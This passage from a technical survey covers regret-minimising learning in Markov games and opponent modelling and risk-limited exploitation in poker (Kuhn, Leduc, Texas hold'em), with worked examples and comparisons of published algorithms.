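With K = 1,000, there are 900 episodes with loss 0 followed by 100 with loss 1. After j of the episodes with loss 1, the running average is j/(900 + j), which reaches only 0.1 at the end. Over those 100 episodes, the estimates that the first-step learner receives add up to about 5, while the agent's actual loss is 100. In general, the estimates add up to at most K^(1/3) and the actual loss is K^(2/3), so the discrepancy is of order K^(2/3).

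The agent can reduce the lag by forgetting faster, but then she has fewer observations for telling good moves from bad ones. If her memory covers about W visits, slow adaptation adds regret of order W, and relearning the same choices adds regret of order K/√W. The two terms are equal when W is K^(2/3), so the total is also of order K^(2/3). Tian and colleagues' algorithm strikes this balance by giving recent episodes extra weight, and its regret is of that order.

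### Restarting when the predictions fail

In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues improved on this for opponents who change little. Their version of V-learning divides the visits to each state into epochs, each about 1 + η times as long as the last. The agent keeps its estimate fixed during an epoch, then computes a new one from that epoch alone and starts a fresh bandit learner. With η = 1/2, the epochs last 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 visits and so on.

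Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, η = 1/H gives an external regret of order √K. Tian and colleagues had left open whether a V-learning method could achieve this. A changing opponent requires a smaller η, but the agent does not know in advance how much the opponent will change. A supervising procedure therefore compares the estimated losses with the losses the agent actually incurs. When the gap grows too large, the procedure restarts V-learning, sometimes with a smaller η.

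The resulting empirical Nash-value regret is of the order of the smaller of two quantities,

√K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK)

L is one more than the number of times the opponent changes his strategy. C is the total distance, over all steps and episodes, between his play and one particular fixed mixture of the strategies he used. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the game, the bound over a million episodes is about 1,000 for an opponent who never changes his strategy and 3,200 for one who changes it nine times. For one who varies his strategy constantly, C is of order K and the bound rises to order K^(2/3), or about 10,000.

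In November the group showed that V-learning with a fixed η cannot avoid the K^(2/3) rate. If η is small, the learners restart so often that they never find out which of three moves is slightly worse. If η is large, an opponent can make a safe state harmful early in a long epoch. The estimate for that state stays at zero until the epoch ends, so the agent keeps going there although another state is safe. This opponent changes strategy only once. The February procedure can restart in response, but its guarantee is no better than K^(2/3) against an opponent who keeps changing.

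### Weighing whole tables of predictions

The algorithm in Liu, Luo and colleagues' November paper achieves an empirical Nash-value regret of order H^(3/2) S √(AK), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability against any opponent. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 to help develop the algorithm and the proofs.

The agent now starts with a large collection of tables instead of revising one estimate per state. Each table gives a fixed prediction of the remaining loss in every state. The global part of the planning is a single set of weights over the tables, shared by all states, which reflect how well each table has done so far. For each table, she also learns which moves to prefer in each state if that table is right.

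After an episode, the agent gives each table a penalty at every state she visited. Leaving out the factors that correct for how she mixes the tables, the penalty is the loss she suffered there, plus the table's prediction for the next state, minus its prediction for the current one. In the two-step example, suppose a table predicts p for the second state. All tables predict 0 for the first state, so the penalty there is p. When the opponent causes a loss of 1, the penalty at the second state is 1 − p. The total is 1 for every table, which equals the agent's loss. Even a table that wrongly predicts no loss at the second state therefore receives the full penalty, whereas V-learning's estimate passed almost none of the loss back to the first step.

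The predictions no longer cancel neatly when the agent mixes the advice of many tables. The tables recommend different moves, so the ones whose advice led her to a state may not be the ones she relies on there. In the local part of the planning, she therefore chooses a separate mix of tables for each state. If she always relied on the table with the lowest prediction for her current state, the charges would never understate her loss. But that table may have very little global weight, which makes its charges noisy. Before each episode, she chooses the mixes that minimize the worst-case sum of these two errors. She has to allow for every possible pattern of transitions, since the opponent may have a hidden move that he has never used.

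The dependence on K and A is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The known lower bound is of order H√(SAK), so the guarantee may be too large by a factor of √(HS), or about 3.2 in a game with two steps and five states.

### The price in computing

Once losses are divided by H, the predictions lie on a grid with spacing 1/(HK), so there can be up to (HK + 1)^S tables. For two steps, 1,000 episodes and five states, this is 2,001⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁶. The algorithm needs at most 1,001⁴ of them in this game, about 10¹², because it fixes the first step's predictions at zero and never predicts more loss than the remaining steps can cause. But the bound on computing time grows with the number of tables to the power 3.5, which is about 10⁴² here before counting states and episodes. V-learning would need only a few numbers for each state.

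For a game this small, the agent can use a cruder method. As Liu, Luo and colleagues note in the February paper, she can list every strategy that makes no random choices and run a bandit algorithm over the list. With three moves in each of five states, there are 3⁵ = 243 such strategies, and her regret is of order H√(243K). With three moves in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion strategies. Nobody has yet found a method whose regret is of order √K against every opponent and whose computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

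## Poker: learning a strategy from cards that are rarely shown

In poker the opponent's moves are public, but his cards usually stay hidden. A player who folds gives up the pot without showing his cards, so the agent sees the opponent's cards only in a showdown, when nobody has folded. Statisticians call such data censored. The agent's own strategy also limits what she can learn, because it affects which situations arise and which hands reach a showdown.

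### Kuhn poker and Leduc poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The agent moves first and either bets a chip or passes. If she bets, the opponent either calls by matching the bet or folds. If she passes, he either passes too, which leads to a showdown, or bets, and then she calls or folds. The higher card wins a showdown.

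Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, leave out clearly bad moves such as folding a King. The opponent's strategy then depends on two probabilities, that of calling a bet with the Queen and that of bluffing with the Jack after the agent passes. In equilibrium he does each with probability 1/3, and the agent loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The agent has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each γ between 0 and 1, in which she bets the King with probability γ, bets the Jack with probability γ/3, and calls with the Queen with probability (1 + γ)/3.

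Leduc poker has six cards, two of each rank. Each player starts with one chip in the pot and one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card and a second round follows, with larger bets. A player can face 468 different decisions in Leduc poker, compared with six in Kuhn poker.

### A fold that hides a mistake

Suppose the opponent always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack two times in three, twice the equilibrium rate. The agent thinks the opponent never bluffs, so when she passes with the Queen and he bets, she folds and loses 1 chip. Calling would have lost her 2 chips against the King but won her 2 against the Jack.

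In 60 hands in which she passes with the Queen, he holds the King about 30 times and the Jack about 30 times. He bets with all the Kings and 20 of the Jacks. If she folds to every bet, she loses 50 chips on those hands, 30 more than if she called every time. But when she folds she doesn't see his card, so the only cards she sees are the ten Jacks with which he passed. If she counts only those, she will conclude that he never bluffs, and more hands will make her more certain of it.

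She can correct the mistake by counting the cards she has not seen. Half of his cards should be Jacks, so about 20 Jacks are missing, and he must have bet with them. This works here because his pass always leads to a showdown. But in larger games, either player may fold in any round, and the agent often cannot work out which cards are missing.

An agent who plays the equilibrium strategy with γ = 0 never bets, so she never finds out how the opponent responds to a bet.

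### Learning from hands that end in a fold

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, work that they first presented in 2005, give the agent a belief over complete opponent strategies and update it after every hand. After a showdown, the probability of the hand under a given strategy is proportional to the product of the probabilities of the opponent's moves with the card he showed. After a fold, they add up this product over every card he could have held:

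P(hand | σ) ∝ Σ_c Πᵢ σ(bᵢ | c, hᵢ)

Here σ is the strategy, c a possible card, bᵢ the opponent's i-th move and hᵢ what both players could see before it.

Suppose the Kuhn agent considers two types of opponent, one that bluffs with the Jack two times in three and one that does so one time in five. If he bets and she folds the Queen, the odds shift towards the frequent bluffer by a factor of (1 + 2/3) / (1 + 1/5), or about 1.4. If she calls and he shows a Jack, the factor is 3.3. After the 60 hands above, the odds are about 2,100 to 1 in favour of the frequent bluffer, although she has never seen him bluff.

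For Leduc poker, Southey and colleagues used a prior that allows almost any mix of folding, calling and raising in each situation. Exact calculation with so many strategies is expensive, so they drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and updated only the probabilities of those. They compared three ways of responding:

- **Bayesian best response** earns the most on average over all the sampled strategies, weighted by their probabilities.
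- **Maximum a posteriori response** is the best response to the most probable sampled strategy.
- **Thompson's response** applies Thompson sampling to the 1,000 strategies.

In matches of 200 hands against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three Bayesian methods did better than an older program that estimated the opponent's play from observed frequencies. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable test for a Bayesian method. The three did about equally well because the belief settled almost entirely on one of the 1,000 strategies in fewer than 20 hands.

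Against an equilibrium opponent, whom nobody can beat on average, the older program did slightly worse than the others. Southey and colleagues attribute this to the same problem as in the Kuhn example. The program could infer that its opponent always had a winning hand and start folding, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

In Texas hold'em, the full casino game, a player almost never meets the same situation twice. A useful prior therefore has to link situations, so that a bluff in one hand gives evidence about bluffing in others. Southey and colleagues used an expert's ten-parameter model. Over 200 hands, Thompson's response did about as well as the older program, with a small lead late in the match.

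### Models that never become accurate

A belief that settles quickly on one sampled strategy may settle on the wrong one. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) calls a method consistent if its model approaches the true strategy of an opponent who never changes, whatever strategies the method has sampled. He shows with two rock-paper-scissors examples that Bayesian best response with sampled strategies is not consistent.

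In one example, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but none of the three sampled strategies plays it more than half the time. The model of the opponent is a weighted average of these samples, so its probability for rock can never reach 80%.

In the other, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which is the average of the three samples. The table gives each sample's probabilities for the three moves and the product of those probabilities.

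| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

After t rounds, each sample's weight is roughly proportional to its product raised to the power t/3. Sample A's weight therefore approaches 1, although the correct model would weight all three samples equally. As with the two types of commuter, Bayes' rule converges on the best single type rather than the best mixture.

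An inaccurate model costs the agent money only if it leads her to a worse reply. In the first example it doesn't, because paper is the best response to both the real opponent and the sample her belief settles on.

Ganzfried's remedy is to search all possible strategies instead of a sample. For every sequence r of the opponent's own cards and moves, such as betting with the Jack, let y_r be the probability that his strategy gives to the moves in it. The agent chooses these numbers to maximise

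Σ_r (α_r − 1) log y_r + Σₜ log( Σ_{r ∈ oₜ} q_r y_r )

The first sum is the prior, with parameters α_r of at least 1. In the second, oₜ contains the sequences consistent with what she saw in hand t, and q_r is the relative probability of sequence r given the deal. At each decision, the y values of the opponent's options must add up to the y value of the sequence leading to it. Since the logarithm of a weighted sum is concave, any local maximum is global, and standard methods can find it.

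Ganzfried tested this in Kuhn poker against 100 opponents drawn at random from the prior. The sampling methods used ten samples each. The table gives the average expected winnings per hand after 3,000 hands.

| Agent | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| Maximum a posteriori response | 0.537 |
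| Most profitable equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

All the models earned more than three times as much as the equilibrium strategy, so using a model mattered far more here than whether the model was consistent. The gap between the methods would probably be even smaller with the 1,000 samples that Southey and colleagues used.

Consistency also requires continued exploration. Ganzfried's proof assumes that the agent keeps playing each of a set of strategies that together reveal everything about the opponent, and plays each in at least some minimum share of hands. Always playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee this. If the revealing strategies earn less than the best response, the total loss from playing them grows in proportion to the number of hands.

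Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) show in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* that the agent does not need to learn the opponent's exact strategy. She needs only a model that she could not distinguish from the true strategy however she played. Because she always sees what she wins, such a model gives her the same winnings as the true strategy. Their method also ignores situations that could not have occurred in any hand so far. It was 269 times faster than Ganzfried's on average when the agent moved first and 32 times faster when she moved second.

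In one test, the agent played 4,680 hands of Leduc poker and updated its model of the opponent after each. Nguyen and colleagues measured its regret on a scale where 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the regret from assuming that the opponent moves at random. Against opponents with arbitrary strategies, their method averaged 0.49 and Ganzfried's 0.54. When they made the agent move at random 10% of the time, which satisfies the exploration condition in their proof, its regret rose to 1.4, because the match was too short for the extra information to make up for the losses from random moves.

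Nguyen and colleagues also tried a method that describes the opponent as a mixture of 48 ready-made strategies. When the opponent was such a mixture, regret fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. When he wasn't, the methods that relied on these strategies did worse than assuming that he played at random.

### When to stop exploring in a short match

A match against a person may last only 50 or 100 hands. Hoehn and colleagues studied such short matches in Kuhn poker, using an agent that explores until a chosen hand and then plays the strategy it has learned works best. They compared two ways for the agent to learn. One estimates the two numbers that describe the opponent's strategy, starting from a weak prior, and then plays the best response. The other uses a version of EXP3 to choose among six ready-made counter-strategies and one equilibrium strategy.

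To explore, the estimating agent always bets with the Jack, always calls with the Queen and bets with the King half the time, which brings as many hands as possible to a showdown. Against an opponent who called with the Queen 17% of the time and bluffed with the Jack 20% of the time, the estimating agent needed about 200 hands to come close to the best response. EXP3 had not come close after 900. Its scores depend on chips won, which vary greatly with the cards, whereas the estimating agent learns directly from the opponent's moves.

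The best response to this opponent wins about 0.048 chips per hand, while an equilibrium strategy loses 0.056. Over 200 hands, that is a gain of about 10 chips instead of a loss of about 11. Learning the opponent's strategy fully would take the whole match, so Hoehn and colleagues looked for the point at which switching from exploring to exploiting gives the highest total winnings. Switching at hand 50 came close to the best total for every match length they tried, up to 400 hands, and worked well against all six opponents.

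A strong prior did more harm than good. An agent that began with the equivalent of 20 imaginary observations instead of two adapted too slowly, especially when those observations were misleading.

Hoehn and colleagues also found that some equilibrium strategies are better for exploring than others. All of them guarantee the same −1/18 per hand, but the agent learned more by playing those with γ above 0.7. The opponent gets to decide whether to call with the Queen in 2γ/9 of all hands, which is 22% when γ = 1 and zero when γ = 0. The agent can therefore get some information without lowering her guaranteed payoff.

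### How much the agent can see safely

Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, measures how much of this information is available. Let v be the payoff that the agent's equilibrium strategy guarantees, and S(ρ) the set of ρ-safe strategies, which guarantee at least v − ρ. The safe observation capacity of a situation I, which includes the opponent's hidden card, is

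κ_ρ(I) = max_{x ∈ S(ρ)} ω_x(I)

where ω_x(I) is the probability that the deal and the agent's own moves under strategy x allow I to arise.

In Kuhn poker, let I be the situation in which the opponent holds the Queen and faces a bet. With ρ = 0 the agent must play an equilibrium strategy, so the capacity of I is 2/9, reached at γ = 1. To create the situation more often, she must bet with the Jack more often than equilibrium allows. Each 0.01 chips of guaranteed payoff she gives up adds half a percentage point to the capacity. The capacity reaches its maximum of 1/3 when she always bets with both the Jack and the King, which lowers her guarantee by 2/9 of a chip per hand.

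Guo proves that the capacity rises with ρ in straight segments that never get steeper, so the first sacrifice yields at least as much information as later ones of the same size. If no equilibrium strategy reaches a situation, the capacity there starts at zero and at first grows in proportion to ρ, so halving a small sacrifice doubles the number of hands needed.

The number of hands needed to estimate the opponent's behaviour to within ε is roughly proportional to 1/(κ π ε²), where π is the probability that he plays to reach the situation and then doesn't fold. This assumes that the agent can bring every such hand to a showdown and learns quickly enough how often he reaches the situation. She works out how often he folds by subtraction, as with the missing Jacks. If she counted only the shown cards, her confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value as she collected more data.

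Guo's algorithm, Safe Active De-censoring, works in four steps:

1. The agent plays her equilibrium strategy for a while and looks for public betting frequencies that differ from equilibrium play.
2. She picks strategies from S(ρ) that bring the suspicious situations to a showdown as often as possible.
3. She plays these strategies and works out which opponent strategies are consistent with the results.
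4. She chooses the strategy in S(ρ) with the best worst-case result against those opponents.

Guo tested the algorithm on a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas hold'em, with a million hands and ρ = 0.5 chips. One opponent folded too often in the final round. With public betting data alone, the agent earned 0.688 chips per hand more than her equilibrium guarantee. With the algorithm she earned 0.810 more, close to the 0.828 she could have earned within S(ρ) if she had known the opponent's strategy. Against an equilibrium opponent, the algorithm detected no deviation and kept to the equilibrium strategy. The agent took a real risk for these gains, since ρ was half of each player's initial stake.

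The screening in the first step misses an opponent whose mistakes cancel out in the public betting data. He might fold too many strong hands and call with too many weak ones, so that his overall betting frequencies look normal. Guo built such an opponent for a single fixed set of shared cards. With public data alone, the agent could not guarantee more than her equilibrium payoff of −0.065, however many hands she played. When she set aside some hands to test situations that looked normal, she detected him in all 30 runs, and her guarantee rose to 0.655 after a million hands. This guarantee assumes that he doesn't change his play, while the v − ρ limit holds against any opponent.

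### Learning a reply without modelling the opponent

An agent can also learn a best response without working out the opponent's hidden cards. If the opponent's strategy never changes, poker becomes a Markov decision process in which each state is everything the agent has seen and done so far in the current hand. Each state can arise in only one way, so the states form a tree. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats each complete deterministic strategy as one arm of a slot machine.

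Kuhn poker has only 64 such strategies for the first player, but larger games have far too many to test one by one, so Shah and colleagues share data between them. The value of a strategy s is

V(s) = Σ_z q(z) r(z)

where z runs over the endings that s allows, r(z) is the known payoff there, and q(z) is the probability that the cards and the opponent lead to z when the agent plays towards it. Every hand played with a strategy that allows z helps to estimate q(z), whether or not the hand ends there. A hand in which the agent passes with the Queen and calls therefore counts towards every strategy that would do the same.

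The algorithm UCB-T works like UCB1, with a bonus of √(8 ln(1/δ) / (3m)) for each strategy, where m is the number of hands that provide data on the strategy's least-tested ending and δ is a small error probability that shrinks over time. It finds the best strategy by working backwards through the tree, without listing every strategy. Its regret against a fixed opponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of hands, as UCB1's does. However, the factor multiplying the logarithm can be large, because it grows with the square of the number of endings and with the inverse square of the gaps between strategies.

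Shah and colleagues also tested a related algorithm, LUCB-T, which plays until it can identify a nearly optimal strategy with a chosen level of confidence. With an allowed error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, it took about 531,000 hands of Kuhn poker, while a method that tested all 64 strategies separately took 114,000. In a five-card version with 1,024 strategies, LUCB-T took 942,000 hands and separate testing took 2.1 million. Sharing data between strategies reduced the number of hands only in the larger game, and even there LUCB-T needed far more hands than Hoehn and colleagues' agent needed to play well.

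UCB-T had lower regret than two established game-playing algorithms in Leduc poker and in a version of noughts and crosses with hidden information and over ten million states. But UCT, a popular search method without comparable guarantees, did better than UCB-T on the smaller problems. In all these games the opponent played a near-equilibrium strategy, against which even a perfect response earns little more than the game value. The tests therefore measure how quickly an agent learns to stop losing, not how much it could win from a weak player.

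## Poker: exploiting an opponent with a limit on the risk

Once the agent has a model of her opponent, playing the best response to it is risky, even if the model is nearly right. A best response always chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, however small its lead, so a tiny difference in the model can produce an extreme strategy. Suppose she estimates that a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each. Her best response is to play paper in every round. This gains 0.01 points a round on average if she is right, but loses a full point a round if he notices and switches to scissors.

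In poker, too, exploiting an opponent can make an agent exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed exact best responses to several flawed opponents in Leduc poker. The response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips a hand, about half the maximum possible in the game. An agent can also lose money to an opponent she has modelled wrongly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, gave an agent a slightly wrong model of her opponent. When she trusted it completely for the rest of each hand, she was 33 times as exploitable as when she gave it no weight, and her small average profit against the opponent became a loss 17 times as large.

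An opponent can also create the error on purpose, like a poker player who bluffs recklessly in small pots to set up a large one. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this by an older name, the "being taught and exploited" problem. Li and Huang simulated it with an opponent who showed a clear weakness and then played the best response to the agent's new strategy once she had adapted. An agent with no limit on her risk lost 1.25 chips a hand on average, and her expected loss reached 3.24 chips in the worst hands.

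No strategy removes the trade-off between gain and risk. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) demonstrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose her model predicts that the opponent always shows heads. If she shows heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, she earns λ on average when the model is right and −λ when he always shows tails. With perfect foresight she would earn 1 in both cases, so she falls short by 1 − λ in the first and 1 + λ in the second. These shortfalls add up to 2 for every λ, and no other strategy gives a smaller sum.

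### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for three different limits on the agent's loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) requires the agent's expected total over the whole match to be at least the game value multiplied by the number of rounds. The algorithm that Müller and colleagues designed for players who see only their own results allows a small constant loss, however long the match. Other methods, including Guo's poker algorithm, limit the expected loss in each hand, so the possible total loss grows with the number of hands. Guo's limit also covers the hands that the agent plays only to gather information.

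The table compares the three for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against the opponent who plays rock half the time.

| What the limit applies to | Most she can expect to lose | What she can do against this opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total, no loss allowed | 0 points | Mix equally throughout and gain nothing |
| Expected total, constant loss allowed | 2 points | Exploit him slightly at first and freely much later |
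| Each round, loss of 0.1 allowed | 1,000 points | Gain 0.05 a round, or 500 points |

A limit on the risk per round allows the largest loss in a long match, but it also lets the agent start exploiting the opponent at once.

Two other definitions of safety lie between these. McCracken and Bowling's method, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, gives the agent a risk allowance that grows each round, for example by 1/t points in round t. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to about 9.8 points, so the possible loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the method is proven safe only for an endless match. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, an algorithm is safe if its expected payoff exceeds the game value with high probability. The paper's algorithm keeps a set of possible opponent strategies that very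 probably contains the real one.

### Gifts

In 2015, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that an agent can exploit an opponent without putting the game value at risk, by risking only what it has gained from the opponent's past mistakes. They had at first conjectured that this was impossible, which seems plausible because every departure from equilibrium play can lose to some reply.

A gift is an opponent's strategy that does worse than a best response against at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent can earn more than the game value without taking any risk.

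In plain rock-paper-scissors, an opponent cannot make the kind of mistake that Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, one that loses to an equilibrium strategy. The only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, which earns zero on average against everything, so even always playing rock is a best response to it. An agent that is safe in Ganzfried and Sandholm's sense can therefore never exploit a player who always plays rock. To do so, it would have to stop mixing equally and risk an expected loss, with no winnings from earlier gifts to cover that loss.

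Adding one bad move for the opponent changes this. Suppose he can also fumble, which loses to everything. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| | He plays rock | He plays paper | He plays scissors | He fumbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **She plays paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **She plays scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The game value is still 0, and mixing equally is still her only equilibrium strategy. But each fumble now gives her 1 point more than the game value. She keeps a tally k of such expected winnings, starting from zero. After each round she updates it by

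k ← k + u(x, b) − v

where x is the mixture she played, b the move he made and v the game value. In the next round she may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most k. The tally can't fall below zero, so her expected total can't fall below the game value.

After one fumble the tally is 1, which is enough for her to play paper with certainty. Against the opponent who usually plays rock half the time, the tally rises by 1 with probability 1/2, stays the same with probability 1/4 and falls by 1 with probability 1/4. It has a 1/2 chance of ever reaching zero, and if it does, she must play all three moves with equal probability until he fumbles again. She could instead play a cautious mixture of paper 13 times in 30, rock 10 times and scissors 7 times, whose exploitability is 0.1. This lowers her chance of ever running out to below 1%, but she gains only 0.05 a round instead of 0.25.

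The tally must count expected rather than actual winnings. Suppose she plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability in the first round and wins, which happens a third of the time. If she then risked that point by playing paper, an opponent who knew her method would play scissors. Her expected total for the two rounds would be −1/3, below the game value.

One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, as described by Jeary and Turrini, plays an equilibrium strategy until the tally covers the exploitability of the full best response, then switches to that response. Another approach, according to Liu and colleagues, is to compute in every round the most profitable strategy the tally allows. This requires solving the whole game each time, which limits the method to small games.

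### Gifts in Kuhn poker

Many mistakes in poker are not gifts, because the agent's equilibrium strategies do not profit from them. If an opponent in Kuhn poker calls with the Queen or bluffs with the Jack too often, all the agent's equilibrium strategies still lose exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The frequent bluffer of the previous section therefore gives the agent no extra winnings to risk, although a best response would win money from him.

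Calling a bet with the Jack is a mistake, because the Jack can't win a showdown. Suppose the opponent always does this and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. The agent's best equilibrium strategy against him is to always bet with the King. She holds the King against his Jack in one hand in six, and his call then loses him an extra chip, so her average winnings rise from −1/18 to 1/9 chips per hand. The equilibrium strategy that never bets would gain her nothing from his mistake.

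She may see his card after a hand, but not his strategy, so the algorithm adds to her tally cautiously. After each hand it assumes that he plays the best reply to her strategy in every situation except the one she has just seen. When he calls with the Jack, it adds 1/6 of a chip to the tally. His habit of calling with the Jack gives her an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, but she sees it in only one hand in six, so the tally grows at a sixth of the true rate. If he folds and his card stays hidden, she can't tell whether he made a mistake.

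After he calls with the Jack once, she can already try the best response, which is to bet with the Queen and the King and pass with the Jack. This strategy earns 2/9 of a chip per hand against this opponent, twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy, and its exploitability is 1/9. If he plays that hand without a mistake, her tally falls from 1/6 to 1/18, and she has to return to equilibrium play. If he calls with the Jack again, her tally rises by 2/9.

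All this requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10^161. They replace the game value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose she starts by playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Her worst case is −0.25 a round, against scissors. When her opponent plays rock, she expects to win 0.25, so the tally rises by 0.5. The weaker starting strategy creates gifts in a game that had none, but only because gifts are now measured against a lower payoff. Over 10,000 rounds, she is now guaranteed to lose no more than 2,500 points.

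### Pinning the opponent to the model

An agent who accepts some risk per hand needs a strategy that earns as much as possible for that risk. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced restricted Nash response in 2007 for this purpose. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow her model of him with probability p and plays freely with probability 1 − p. Her strategy therefore has to do well against the model without being easy to exploit for an opponent who doesn't follow it. At p = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

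In rock-paper-scissors, let the model be the opponent who plays rock half the time. The best strategy then depends on p as follows.

| Value of p | Her strategy | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. A player who flips a coin between the best response and equal mixing does worse. She plays paper two-thirds of the time and the other moves a sixth each, so she gains only 0.125 and has an exploitability of 0.5. Johanson and his colleagues proved that no strategy can gain more than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable, or be less exploitable without gaining less.

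In poker, strategies change more gradually with p. When Li and Huang fixed the opponent to an exact model at p = 0.5, the response to one Leduc player who called too often earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against another opponent, the response gained almost nothing until the risk became large, so no single value of p suits every opponent.

In data-biased response, from 2009, the agent chooses separately for each decision how far to trust her model of the opponent, instead of once for the whole hand. She can therefore rely heavily on the model in situations where she has seen him often, and allow for any play where she has little evidence.

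### Re-solving the rest of a hand

The agent's model of her opponent changes as she plays, and re-solving the whole game after every hand is slow. A program can instead start from a blueprint, a strategy computed in advance for the whole game, and improve it only for the rest of the current hand. Strong poker programs already did this to get closer to equilibrium play. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to exploitation with Safe Exploitation Search (SES).

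Once play reaches a certain point, SES estimates which cards the opponent probably holds from how he has played so far. For each hand he could hold, the improvement is what that hand was worth to him under the blueprint minus what he can win with it against the new strategy. SES maximises a weighted sum of the average improvement over his probable hands and the improvement against his most dangerous hand. The weight on the average, α, runs from 0 for pure safety to 1 for pure exploitation. SES doesn't predict how he will play from that point on, so an error in the opponent model does less damage than it would to a full best response.

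Liu and colleagues prove that the new strategy's exploitability exceeds that of the best possible refinement by at most

2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

Here Δ measures how inaccurate the blueprint's values are, and τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its probability under equilibrium play. Suppose the estimate makes one hand twice as likely as it would be in equilibrium, so that τ is at least 1. The bound then exists only if α is below a third, and at α = 0.2 it is 5Δ instead of 2Δ. The guarantee therefore weakens as the opponent plays worse, which is also when there is more to exploit.

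In one test with a slightly wrong model, SES won about 20% more at α = 0.3 than at α = 0 and was slightly less exploitable. At α = 1, it won less than at α = 0 and was almost twice as exploitable. A restricted Nash response for the whole game needed around 190 seconds of computing per round to win about as much as SES did in 10 seconds, and it was much more exploitable. The right α depends on the opponent and the quality of the model, and Liu and colleagues found no simple way to learn it.

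OX-Search, a method by Ge and colleagues, removes the need to choose α. The new strategy must be no more exploitable than the blueprint, a condition they call adaptation safety. In their rock-paper-scissors example, the blueprint plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, so it loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. A strategy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is equally exploitable, but wins an average of 0.25 a round against the same opponent.

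OX-Search maximises the agent's improvement, averaged across the hands the opponent probably holds, provided no hand he might hold becomes worth more to him than under the blueprint. A false model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's gain but can't make her more exploitable. As in Jeary and Turrini's approach, the agent has room to exploit the opponent because the blueprint is flawed. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium strategy, OX-Search could only choose among other equilibrium strategies.

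In Ge and colleagues' tests on Leduc poker and a larger game, Flop Hold'em, OX-Search stayed less exploitable than the blueprint even when the opponent model was badly wrong. It earned more than SES in Flop Hold'em and about as much in Leduc. Assuming the opponent would follow the model for the rest of the hand earned more in Leduc when the model was nearly right, but did much worse as the model's errors grew.

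### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's method, CS-RNR, has a fixed risk budget for each hand. It exploits only those weaknesses that the data have confirmed, and it computes the exploitability of every new strategy before playing it. The name stands for confidence-scheduled restricted responses. In Leduc poker it works as follows:

1. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, according to the betting round, the strength of his cards and whether he faces a raise. If his card stays hidden, it divides the observation among the cards he could have held.
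2. For each action in each group, it computes a confidence sequence, a range for the true frequency that stays valid however often the agent looks at it. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't have this property, and an agent who checked one after every hand would sooner or later see a false weakness.
3. It flags an action if the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The model then assumes the smallest deviation that the range allows. If he should raise 20% of the time and the range is 38% to 62%, the model raises his frequency by 18 points.
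4. It computes a response with the opponent pinned to this model, trying higher or lower values of p.
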